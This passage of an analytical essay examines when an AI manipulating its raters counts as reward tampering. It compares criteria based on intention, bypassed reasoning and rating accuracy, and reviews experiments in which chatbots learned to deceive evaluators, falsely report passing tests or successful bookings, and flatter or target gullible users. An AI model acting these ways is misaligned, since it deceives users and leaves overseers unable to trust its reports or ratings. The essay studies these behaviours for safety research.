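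Approval and error are related in the same way. If approval and error are separate variables, the approval seeker intends the approval, and the error is a side effect like the burned car. If a single variable represents "approves a broken program", the approval seeker intends the error. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a single variable suits someone who can't imagine one thing without the other. An approval seeker that sometimes wins approval with working code can presumably tell approval and error apart, so separate variables seem right. Strictly, the reward seeker doesn't intend the error either, since it has no use for errors as such.

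If tampering requires an aim to corrupt the measurement, a system that seeks approval can drug its overseers to win their approval and still not be tampering. If aiming at any part of the reward process is enough, the same system tampers every time it fixes a bug, because it does that for approval too.

### Which part of the process a system values

Training might lead a system to value a stored number, a rater's approval, or something else. Carlsmith points out that during training, doing well at one stage of the reward process nearly always goes with doing well at the others. Systems that value different stages can therefore look alike until doing well at one stage no longer goes with doing well at the others.

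Systems with different goals could act very differently. A system that values good-looking test logs would fake the logs and ignore the score. One that values the stored number would edit it, even in a file that the training algorithm never reads. One that wants training to reinforce its current behavior would gain nothing from that edit. Carlsmith also describes a system that seeks reward only as a means, for instance because it wants its designers to get raises.

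A system could also value what the raters of some past year would have thought of its work. Nothing it does to today's raters can change what the earlier ones would have thought, so it has little reason to drug, flatter or lie to anybody now. Carlsmith considers this kind of goal less likely than one that follows the current process, because once the raters' standards change, training will correct a system that still follows the old ones. He also warns that caring about a hypothetical verdict might still give a system reasons to seek power. Even so, the example shows that "aims at the reward process" can describe both a system that drugs its raters and one that leaves them alone.

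The boundary between the task and the reward process can also be unclear. Carlsmith starts the reward process roughly where observation and evaluation start, and concedes that the line "can get blurry fast". An assistant's message to its rater documents the fix, which is part of the job, but the rater also uses the message as evidence to judge the fix. An assistant that tries to write a convincing message is therefore aiming at both the task and the reward process. Carlsmith doubts that a single privileged "specified goal" would survive much scrutiny, because it depends on which parts one assigns to the reward process. Appealing to the system's aims was supposed to avoid the need to draw this boundary, but the appeal depends on having already drawn it.

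### Manipulation by habit

The system with the "All tests pass" habit poses the opposite problem. Ward and colleagues propose testing for intention from behavior alone, by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the system then does something else. They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent is supposed to collect a coin, normally at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of an agent trained on levels like these, it ignored the coin and kept running to the end, so it did not intend to collect the coin. An agent trained with coins in many different places did change course.

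By this test, the system with the habit does not intend to influence anyone. It would still write "All tests pass" if told that the rater had already recorded a 5 or that nobody would read the message. Yet raters believe the sentence and give 5s to broken fixes. A reward seeker could send the same words to the same rater with the same result, but under the proposal only the reward seeker's message would count as tampering. A developer cleaning up the ratings would have to throw out those that followed either message.

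The habit isn't an accident, either. Training kept the sentence because raters believed it, even though nothing in the system refers to raters. Everitt and Hutter allow for this. Citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett's line that "competence often precedes comprehension", they don't assume that an agent needs advanced causal reasoning to use an instrumental goal.

This system might still count as tampering under several weaker notions of intention. According to Carroll, Chan and colleagues, the philosopher Baron argues that human manipulators needn't be aware of any intent to manipulate, as long as they intend some goal and are reckless about how they reach it. A reward seeker fits that description well, but a system that only repeats a sentence has no goal to pursue recklessly. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* requires only that one *can understand* the system as planning, and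 an observer who saw the sentence work in thousands of conversations might well call it a strategy. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, similarly cite a definition on which a manipulative system "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change someone intentionally and covertly. Ward and colleagues object that it isn't clear what this means. If reliably affecting people is enough to satisfy the "as if", the definition no longer depends on the system's aims.

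Lawyers can also look elsewhere for the intention. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists the intentions of the designers, the product and the user as possible sources, along with the system's foreseeable effect. The designers of this assistant presumably never wanted it to misreport its tests, and a foreseeable effect isn't an intention. The European Parliament's 2023 amendments to the AI Act, which Franklin and colleagues quote, cover both intention and effect by referring to techniques with "the objective to or the effect of" materially distorting behavior.

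Klenk's indifference criterion, the subject of *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), is more promising. Influence is manipulative on this criterion if it aims to be effective and isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons. "Aim" can be read as the function of a means of influence, without reference to anyone's intention. "All tests pass" then counts as manipulation, because its function is to get high scores. But that function comes from the history of training, so this reading again leaves out the system's own aims. Truthful explanations could also count as manipulation, since training may have kept them because they got high scores.

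The best argument for defining tampering by intention is that a system can't become very capable through unthinking habits alone. Ward and colleagues cite a result by Richens and Everitt that a system which performs nearly optimally under many changes to its environment must encode an approximate causal model of it. A system that could manipulate any rater in any situation would then have to represent raters in some form, which is a good reason to expect the most capable manipulators to have something like intentions. But this argument doesn't cover stock phrases used out of habit, and one that most raters believe can spoil thousands of ratings.

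Such a representation might also be hard to find. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that an AI may divide the world differently from people, so its planning might not look like planning to influence anyone. A model's written account of its reasons may not help either, since training can distort it.

### If the rater knew

A defender of intention can avoid much of this by asking what the system would do if the rater knew how it was winning approval. A system that would stop was relying on the rater's ignorance. In notation adapted from Ward and colleagues, let $\Gamma(\mathcal{M})$ be what the system does in a situation $\mathcal{M}$, and $\mathcal{M}_K$ the same situation except that the rater knows. An act $a$ is tampering if

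$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) = a \qquad\text{but}\qquad \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_K) \neq a$$

For the reward seeker, this gives the right answer in all four test cases. A rater who knows about the edit changes the score back, and one who knows about the coffee doesn't drink it. A rater who knows that the tests failed might give the lie a 1, which is worse than the 2 for a plain admission, so the assistant admits the failure. The truthful explanation still gets a 5 if the rater knows that the assistant is seeking a high score, because the fix works for the reasons given. Honest repairs also pass. The verdicts are the same for the approval seeker on everything it has reason to do.

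This is the best version of the proposal, and it is close to how experts already use the words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs.

However, some kinds of influence work even when the rater knows about them. Franklin and colleagues give the example of guilt trips, which can work on people who know they are being guilt-tripped. An assistant that writes "I'll be shut down if you give me less than a 5" might keep writing it even when the rater is fully informed. Experiments can test how often disclosure removes an influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, measures shifts in users' beliefs to test whether an interface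 that discloses manipulation can counter its effects.

Threats are a worse problem, because they work only if the rater knows about them. An assistant that threatens to publish a rater's private messages has nothing to gain from secrecy, so the test would not flag it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest a fix. They call influence persuasion if the person is aware of it and meaningfully assents, and coercion if the person is aware but doesn't assent. Requiring assent would rule out the threat. But the drugged rater may assent to the drug if told about it after it has taken effect. Someone then has to decide which version of the rater's assent counts, the same question that arose about what users intended.

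The test can also classify good work as tampering. Suppose an assistant writes in short paragraphs because raters prefer them, and readers do find them clearer. A rater who learned of the motive might feel manipulated and take off a point, and the assistant would then go back to long paragraphs, so the test would count the short ones as tampering.

The test is harder to run on a real system than to state, because telling a system that the rater knows may change more than one thing. For example, Ward and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. They suggest that naming the explosive may have made GPT-4 recognize what the text was, or may have shifted its balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Read naively, however, their behavioral test implies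 that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it changed its behavior once that outcome was guaranteed. An assistant told that its rater will learn everything might similarly become more careful for reasons unrelated to what it intended before.

This test also misses the system with the "All tests pass" habit. That system would write the sentence whatever the rater knew, so the test allows the false assurance. One can fix this by ignoring how the system would react and asking only whether an informed rater would still approve. A rater who knew that no tests had passed would withdraw the 5, so the sentence fails the revised test. This version still has trouble with threats and guilt trips, but because it no longer depends on what the system intends, it treats the same lie the same way whichever of the three systems tells it.

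## Drawing the line without appeal to intention

If the system's aims don't matter, a lie must differ from an honest explanation in its effect on the rater or the rating. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several such differences, mostly drawn from work on how people manipulate each other, where there is no stored score to edit.

### Influence that bypasses reasoning

On a common view, manipulation differs from persuasion in that it bypasses a person's reasoning instead of working through it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study from March 2026 (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues), uses a version of this view. It defines manipulation as influencing a decision by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The word "deliberately" makes intention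 part of the definition, but the rest of the definition works without it.

Drugging the rater weakens their reasoning, while a truthful explanation gives them more to reason with. The false assurance is harder to classify, because a rater who hears that the tests passed and concludes that the fix works has reasoned well from a false premise. DeepMind's definition still covers this case because it includes misrepresentation. Editing the stored score doesn't count as manipulating the rater, since they have finished reasoning by then.

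The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, describes a dilemma for this criterion. If "bypassing" means what hypnosis supposedly does, then guilt trips and nagging don't qualify, because their targets think about them. If it means any non-rational influence, then graphic warnings about smoking qualify, and so does dressing up for a job interview. A coding assistant that lays out its answer neatly does much the same as the job applicant. One could count some appeals to emotion as rational, but deciding which ones is close to the original question.

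### What Google DeepMind measured

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Participants first rated their opinion from 0 to 100 on a question such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public. About a third then read cards that favored one side. The others chatted for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. For half of them, the instructions also required specific manipulative tactics. For the rest, the instructions prohibited deceiving anyone or inventing misinformation. Participants then gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for instance by donating part of their bonus to a fictitious campaign group.

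A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they didn't.

The first group shifted only slightly more than the second, which suggests that these cues were not what changed people's minds. Among participants in the policy experiments who initially disagreed with the side they were about to hear, about 49% switched when the model had instructions to manipulate and 46% when it had only the goal. Among card readers, 31% switched. The table gives the odds of switching relative to the cards, where 1 means no difference.

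| Topic | Model told to use manipulative tactics | Model given only the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 2.10 | 1.83 |
| Finance | 3.44 | 3.05 |
| Health | 1.42 | 0.79 |

The difference between the two instructions was statistically significant only in health. The health cards, which were made to look like reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, and participants found the model repetitive on that topic. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behavior, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on outside sources were associated with more change in belief. These are only correlations, but Akbulut and colleagues reasonably conclude that researchers should measure attempts at manipulation separately from their success.

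The results mean that counting manipulative cues is a poor way to measure how far raters' verdicts have moved. The false sentence "All tests pass" fits none of the eight cues, although it misrepresents information and so fits the definition of manipulation. The shifts in opinion also can't show how much manipulation took place, because ordinary arguments may have caused many of them.

### Hidden influence and harm

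Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Secretly putting a drug in the rater's coffee fits this definition. If the assistant instead offers the drug openly and the rater takes it knowing what it does, the influence is no longer hidden, but the rating is just as worthless.

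The false assurance is partly hidden because the rater sees it but doesn't know it is false. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that people may also not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is running. If any such ignorance is enough to make an influence hidden, a truthful explanation counts as hidden too, because few raters know how training shaped it. The edited score may be secret, but it doesn't influence the rater.

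Nagging is the hardest case for this criterion because it is done openly. A parent whose teenager keeps asking for a new phone knows what is going on, and so does a rater whose assistant asks for a 5 after every message until the rater gives in. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behavior in language models, counts influence as manipulation only if it is covert and interferes with, overrides or bypasses rational deliberation. This definition excludes both the nagging assistant and the drug that the rater takes knowingly.

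Harm to the rater is another possible way to draw the line. Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite one definition on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off on balance without it. The drug harms the rater. The false assurance may not, since a paid annotator usually earns the same for a wrong rating, and the developer suffers the consequences. Editing the score doesn't harm the rater either, and a truthful explanation takes up a minute of their time at most.

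Harm to the rater is the wrong test for tampering, because flattery may make an annotator happier while making their ratings useless. The Stanford entry describes a case where manipulation helps its target by keeping her from returning to an abusive partner, though it still seems that honest means would have been better.

DeepMind's study handles such cases by separating harm in the outcome from harm in the process. Under its definition, manipulation always causes process harm because it undermines the person's ability to deliberate. But this definition adds only a moral judgment to the criterion of bypassed reasoning. The European Union's AI Act instead bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

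### Whether the rating still tracks the work

A developer who uses raters to measure quality cares most about whether their verdicts still depend on the quality of the work. For bug fixes, one can measure this with

$$T = P(\text{approve} \mid \text{fix works}) - P(\text{approve} \mid \text{fix fails})$$

A perfect rater has $T = 1$. If $T = 0$, the verdict carries no information about the fix. On this criterion, an influence is improper if it lowers $T$. The same formula works for stored scores if a high score counts as approval.

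Suppose a rater working alone approves 80% of working fixes and 20% of broken ones, so $T = 0.6$. In the table, the assistant does the same thing every time.

| What the assistant does every time | Working fixes with a high stored score | Broken fixes with a high stored score | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Changes every low score to a high one | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Drugs the rater into approving everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
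| Writes "All tests pass", and the rater believes it | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Explains truthfully what works and what doesn't | 95% | 5% | 0.9 |

Counting correct verdicts can miss tampering. If 90% of all fixes work, the rater working alone is right 80% of the time, while a drugged rater who approves everything is right 90% of the time. The drug raises average accuracy by making the rater stop judging. $T$ reveals this because it compares verdicts on good work with verdicts on bad work.

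The criterion also covers true statements that mislead. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of keeping someone from flying by telling them about real recent plane crashes. An assistant could likewise report truthfully that twelve tests passed and leave out the three it skipped because they would have failed.

A criterion for tampering that doesn't depend on intention has to apply to a pattern of behavior, because a single lie can make a single rating more accurate. If the assistant falsely says that it ran the tests, but the fix happens to work, the lie may lead the overseer to give a correct 5 instead of a mistaken 2.

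A harder counterexample is a drug that makes the rater *better* at the job. If the assistant secretly puts a stimulant in the rater's coffee, and the rater, now more alert, approves 90% of working fixes and 10% of broken ones, $T$ rises to 0.8. Secretly drugging somebody is outrageous, but the criterion doesn't count this case as tampering. It seems best to accept this result. The assistant has wronged the rater but has not tampered with its reward, just as a robot doesn't tamper by wiping dirt off its own camera. Both actions move the observed reward closer to the intended reward. So the criterion can identify tampering, but it is not a complete guide to how a system should treat people.

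For essays and users' own preferences, though, there may be no independent result to calculate $T$ from. The remaining criteria compare the rater with another version of the same person.

### What would have happened otherwise

One possible baseline is the person as they would have been if the system had done nothing. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) discusses a proposal by Max Harms to penalize an AI for moving people's values away from this baseline. Harms offered it as a stopgap because he knew of no formal way to distinguish good advice from manipulation.

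If the baseline covers the rater's verdict, the criterion rules out the drug and the false assurance. If the baseline also covers the stored score, the criterion rules out the edit. But it rules out the truthful explanation too, because without that explanation the rater would have given the working fix a 2. Byrnes raised a similar objection, that even plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that he meant only terminal values, the things people want for their own sake. On his account, the AI may tell someone that a store is closed, which changes only their plans, but may not tell them harrowing stories about pigs to change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection.

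For raters, though, this repair allows both the explanation and the false assurance, because a lie about test results changes what the rater believes about a program, not what the rater values.

Doing nothing is also hard to define. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask whether the absence of a recommender system means random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. People's views would change without the system too, and might become more polarized. Carroll, Foote and colleagues note that much of the research on AI influence has tried to remove every incentive to influence people. That would make a tutoring system useless, since its task is to change what students believe.

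### What the rater would conclude on reflection

Byrnes considers another baseline, the conclusion a person would reach alone with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. By this standard, influence is counsel if it moves someone toward that conclusion and manipulation if it moves them away. This classifies all four test cases correctly, because with enough time the rater would discover that the tests had failed, see why the unfamiliar fix works, and reject both the altered score and the verdict given under the drug.

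But reflection may not lead to a single conclusion. A commenter on Byrnes's essay imagines experiences that change how much someone cares about cats relative to dogs, with later experiences having less effect. Suppose the first experience shifts the balance by 1/2 and the second by 1/4. If the one that favors cats comes first, the person ends up 1/4 toward cats (1/2 − 1/4). If the one that favors dogs comes first, the person ends up 1/4 toward dogs. An AI that chooses the order therefore determines the conclusion, and there is no more reason to call one order undistorted than the other.

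Byrnes also worries that a person with infinite time to think might go mad, and he asks how many people would end up with true beliefs even under ideal conditions. He has no idea how to train the kind of AI he works on to pursue anything so abstract. Most of this hardly matters for a bug fix, where the verdict on reflection is presumably accurate, but it matters much more for political advice.

### What the rater would have agreed to

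An influence meets the criterion of prior consent if the rater, knowing what it would be, would have agreed to it beforehand. Relying on the rater's judgment before the influence avoids the problem of the drugged rater who approves of the drug afterwards. Most raters would agree to hear a truthful explanation but refuse the drug, the lie and the altered score, so this criterion also classifies the four cases correctly.

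Abram Demski's essay *Legitimate Deliberation* defines a related idea, endorsement, in terms of probability. Alice endorses Bob's belief about a claim $X$ if learning his probability for it would lead her to adopt it:

$$P_{\text{Alice}}\big(X \mid P_{\text{Bob}}(X) = p\big) = p$$

"Bob" can also be Alice at a later time. Suppose a rater thinks a fix is 50% likely to work. If they learned that a truthful explanation would leave them 95% sure, they would have good reason to move to 95% now, but they would stay at 50% if they learned that a drug would have the same effect.

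A rater who trusts the assistant will endorse in advance whatever belief its message produces, including a false one. They would withhold their endorsement only if they knew that the assistant writes "All tests pass" regardless of the results. Prior consent therefore protects a rater only if somebody has accurately described the influence to them.

People can also agree to an influence and still end up manipulated. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that quite a few people who choose coaching or therapy later feel manipulated by the coach or therapist. They had predicted that person's character and skill, which isn't the same as agreeing to anything that person might do. The criterion can also count too much as manipulation. If a proud rater refused all explanations in advance, even a truthful one would count. The Stanford entry describes somebody who keeps offering rational arguments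 to a person who has said the arguments are unwelcome. This goes too far, but it doesn't seem to be manipulation.

### Where the edited score belongs

The table shows which acts each criterion condemns.

| Criterion | Editing the stored score | Drugging the rater | False assurance | Truthful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses or weakens reasoning | No | Yes | Yes, if misinformation counts | No |
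| Is hidden from the rater | No, as it doesn't influence the rater | Yes, if secret | Partly | Only if ignorance of the training counts |
| Harms the rater | No | Yes | Often not | No |
| Makes ratings track the work less well | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Differs from what would have happened without the system | Yes, if it covers the record | Yes | Yes, unless only values count | Yes, unless only values count |
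| Moves away from the conclusion on reflection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lacks prior consent | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the rater knows the message may be false | No |

Criteria based on reasoning, secrecy and harm concern what happened to the rater. Editing a file does nothing to the rater, so under these criteria drugging a person and changing a stored score are different kinds of act. Criteria based on accuracy, reflection and prior consent also apply to the final score, which can go wrong in the rater's head or in the file. By these criteria, both acts count as tampering, as does the false assurance, but the truthful explanation does not.

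This supports the thesis that manipulating a rater is a form of tampering, at least when the rater's role is to measure something. Accuracy is the most useful of the three criteria because developers can test it on real work, without having to imagine what a rater would conclude after unlimited reflection. But somebody still has to decide what counts as good work, so the designers' purposes matter even though the system's own aims do not.

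### Whether manipulation has a precise definition

Byrnes suspects that no definition of manipulation is precise enough to build into a very capable AI. He argues that the everyday idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, people trace the press back to Bob's will and stop there, even though everyone's desires have causes, including the desires they identify with most. The better an AI can predict how a person will respond to each input, the harder it becomes to single out some of those responses as the person's own free choice.

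People also tend to call influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. Byrnes points out that the title of a well-known self-help book, *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, uses "influence" rather than "manipulate." He worries that an AI with a goal of its own could slowly change what people consider acceptable while classifying everything it did as helpful counsel.

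One apparent solution, close to defining tampering by the system's aims, is an adviser that supplies information without caring what people end up believing. Byrnes grants that this fits most people's intuitions, but thinks such an adviser would be useless for explaining anything new and counterintuitive. A good teacher notices where a student is confused and tries another example, which means steering the student toward a particular understanding. If the coding assistant didn't care whether the rater understood its unfamiliar fix, it would have no reason to rewrite a paragraph the rater had misread.

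A commenter suggests that the adviser could aim for people to fully understand the evidence and arguments, without aiming for a particular conclusion. This is a promising compromise for the bug fix, since one can ask the rater to repeat the argument before scoring it. But it doesn't settle which arguments the adviser should present, and a one-sided selection can mislead someone who understands every item in it.

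Some philosophers also doubt that a definition is possible. According to the Stanford entry, Felicia Ackerman argues that no single feature of manipulation is either necessary or sufficient, and Shlomo Cohen sees a continuum with no clear boundary. Both still recognize clear cases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is enough for a legal right against manipulation, and several people who replied to Byrnes would leave the unclear cases to human judgment. These approaches may be adequate for today's paid raters, but Byrnes is worried about a much more capable system, which could gradually change the judgment people use to decide those cases.

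One commenter argues that any working general intelligence must already have some way of keeping its parts from manipulating each other, and that this might supply a precise definition of manipulation. On this view, a general problem-solver breaks a problem into smaller ones and hands each to a part of itself. One part could often reach its own goal more efficiently by overwriting another part's goal, but if the parts did this all the time, the system couldn't solve anything complicated. The commenter admits that the argument doesn't reveal what the definition would be.

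Byrnes answers that human minds don't have such separate parts. Someone who needs to dry a wool sweater before going out won't shrink it in a hot dryer, because they keep in mind that they want to look nice. The commenter replies that people do lose sight of a larger goal when they become absorbed in a smaller one. Byrnes agrees, but says people usually notice the failure later and learn from it.

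The commenter may be right about minds, but the parts of one mind serve a common goal, and the damage shows when that goal suffers. A user and an assistant may have no common goal. A rater hired to measure work is more like one part of a larger system, because the rater has a defined job and manipulation shows up as failure to do it. The argument is therefore more promising for defining a corrupted rating than for defining manipulation in general.

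## What experiments with human and simulated raters show

Researchers can look for corrupted ratings without first agreeing on what manipulation is. The thesis depends partly on whether training on approval teaches models to influence the rater instead of doing the task, and whether models that learn this go on to tamper with code. The main early experiments on both questions date from 2024, when models were much weaker than they are now.

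### Chatbots rewarded by simulated users

To study the first question, Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that behaved well in nearly all of their test conversations before training. In each round, the chatbot talked to users, who gave some conversations a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. Kahneman–Tversky optimization then made the chatbot more likely to repeat behavior that got a thumbs-up and less likely to repeat behavior that got a thumbs-down, and the next round began with the updated chatbot. This method suits the feedback that companies collect for free, because it needs only a rating of each conversation, not a comparison between two answers.

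Language models played the users in four settings, and in most of them the model was another copy of Llama. In each setting, the users had a weakness that a chatbot could exploit.

| Setting | What earns a thumbs-up | What the chatbot learned to do | What happened to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit the user wants to keep | Encourage the habit | Exploited, since the wish was already there |
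| Booking help | Not hearing that the booking failed | Claim that it succeeded, ask for more details as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of the trip | Deceived, or changed if the user gives up the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the dangers | Misled about the risk, then changed by the experience |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views | Exploited |

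The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because the method finds new behavior only through random variation in the chatbot's replies, and the replies that scored best often contradicted the model's safety training. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters.

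Where the chatbot did change its rater, the change lasted for one conversation at most, because the model playing the user kept the same weights throughout. The researchers also chose the weaknesses themselves, and they concede that their advice setting, for instance, is unrealistic. The experiment shows that a chatbot learns through training to find a weakness in raters who have one, but it doesn't measure how common such weaknesses are among people.

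### When only 2% of users are easily swayed

Many people in a therapy-like conversation would probably rate a difficult truth above praise for their drug habit. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version of the therapy setting in which only some users rewarded bad advice. Each user had a short background hinting that they either were gullible and dependent on the chatbot or made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were easily swayed, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving nearly everyone else sound advice. It could also tell the two groups apart by other differences between the backgrounds, without an explicit hint of gullibility.

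Some invented numbers show why training favors this. Say that encouraging a habit earns a thumbs-up from 90% of easily swayed users and 10% of the rest, while sound advice earns one from 40% and 80%. The share of conversations with a thumbs-up is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{encourage everyone:}\quad & 0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1 = 0.116\\
\text{advise everyone soundly:}\quad & 0.02 \times 0.4 + 0.98 \times 0.8 = 0.792\\
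\text{tell the users apart:}\quad & 0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.8 = 0.802
\end{aligned}$$

Targeting the vulnerable users raises the reward by only 0.01, but nothing else in the reward offsets that gain. A developer who looked at average behavior would see a chatbot that gives good advice about 98% of the time.

Paid annotators are somewhat safer from this, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it and can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Annotators who chat with the model themselves are an exception if they reveal something about themselves.

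### Mitigations that backfired

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, making up as much as 75% of it in some runs. The chatbot's harmful behavior in the therapy setting hardly declined, but its scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity improved. Those tests were also poor at detecting harmful chatbots, which often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of users were easily swayed, the scores did not differ.

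The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped, though none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had gone through. But the chatbot learned instead to steer users away from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

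That substitution matters for the argument about tampering because, by removing the lie, the filter favored a form of influence closer to changing the rater. A user who hears that a failed booking succeeded has a false belief about the assistant's work, whereas one who decides against the trip may have no false belief but no longer wants the trip, and so no longer minds that the assistant couldn't book it. Changing what the user wants is also harder to catch, since a helpful travel agent might mention the weather too.

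In the therapy and political settings, filtering failed for another reason. GPT-4o-mini recognized and removed much of the harmful behavior, but the chatbot still learned to produce it consistently from the borderline conversations that got through.

### Reasoning that justifies what training rewarded

In one experiment, Williams and colleagues let a trained therapy chatbot write private notes before it replied. Although training had never rewarded or punished such notes, they nearly always justified the harmful advice, usually as good for the user and sometimes by relying on a misreading of the user's situation. They rarely contained an openly harmful motive. Williams and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do.

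The notes sometimes included plans to manipulate or deceive a user, supposedly for the user's benefit. If tampering is defined by the system's aims, such a plan looks like proof of it. But the notes may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from them.

A follow-up, *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026), points to a related difficulty in inferring a model's aims from its reasoning. Biddulph and Carroll trained a newer and larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on questions from simulated users who held delusional ideas, such as that the new streetlights were watching them. The model saw summaries of each user's past conversations, one of which revealed whether the user trusted AI uncritically or was skeptical of it. It was rewarded for agreeing with the delusions of trusting users and for giving skeptical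 users reasonable answers. The model learned to treat the two groups differently, but its written reasoning rarely explained why.

Biddulph and Carroll compared this with a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and has another language model rewrite the first model's instructions until the reward goes up. The rewritten instructions often described the strategy in plain language, and deleting those passages reduced the behavior. As in the therapy setting, the model exploited the simulated users rather than changing them, because their willingness to reward agreement was part of the setup.

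### Real evaluators who approved wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had real people judge the outputs of two small language models from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. One model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five freelancers hired through Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and weren't told whether an output came from before or after training.

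For the questions, the reward came from a reward model. One version was trained to imitate careful human evaluations of similar answers, and the other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programs, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests, so as a stand-in the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

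Training barely changed how often the models were right. It changed the evaluators' verdicts a good deal:

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, careful evaluations | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
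| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The programming figures allow a rough check on where the extra approval went. Let $c$ be the share of programs that are correct, and $a$ and $f$ the shares of correct and faulty programs that evaluators approve. Then

$$\text{approval} = ca + (1-c)f \qquad\qquad \text{error} = c(1-a) + (1-c)f$$

If $c$ stays the same, the extra approval of faulty programs is half the sum of the two changes, (14.3 + 14.4)/2 = 14.35 points. The extra approval of correct programs is half their difference, (14.3 − 14.4)/2 = −0.05 points. Practically all the new approval therefore went to programs that don't work, and $T = a - f$, the measure of how well verdicts track the work, fell by roughly 18 points.

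After training, the question-answering model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with coherent arguments that contained subtle errors. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually check for. Some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

The evaluators were deceived, but there is no sign that the models changed them. The evaluators took no part in the training, which used fixed rewards, and Wen and colleagues didn't test whether they also became worse at judging other people's programs. The models gamed a fixed measure, and the methods that raised their scores on it also deceived the evaluators.

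The programming result is more interesting for the thesis because no person supplied the reward. The model learned to pass two automated tests and then misled human evaluators. At least in this case, exploiting a machine check and misleading a person took the same skill, probably because the evaluators relied on much the same tests as the machine.

The models had only about seven billion parameters and the evaluators had little time, so the result shouldn't be read as an error rate for professional reviewers or for current models. The experiment also exposed a weakness in a probe that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had been almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on Wen and colleagues' models, whose misleading behavior nobody had planned.

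### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The following year, a similar problem affected ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began fully restoring the previous version the next day.

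Besides adding the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, the update changed ChatGPT's memory and used fresher training data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on giving too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

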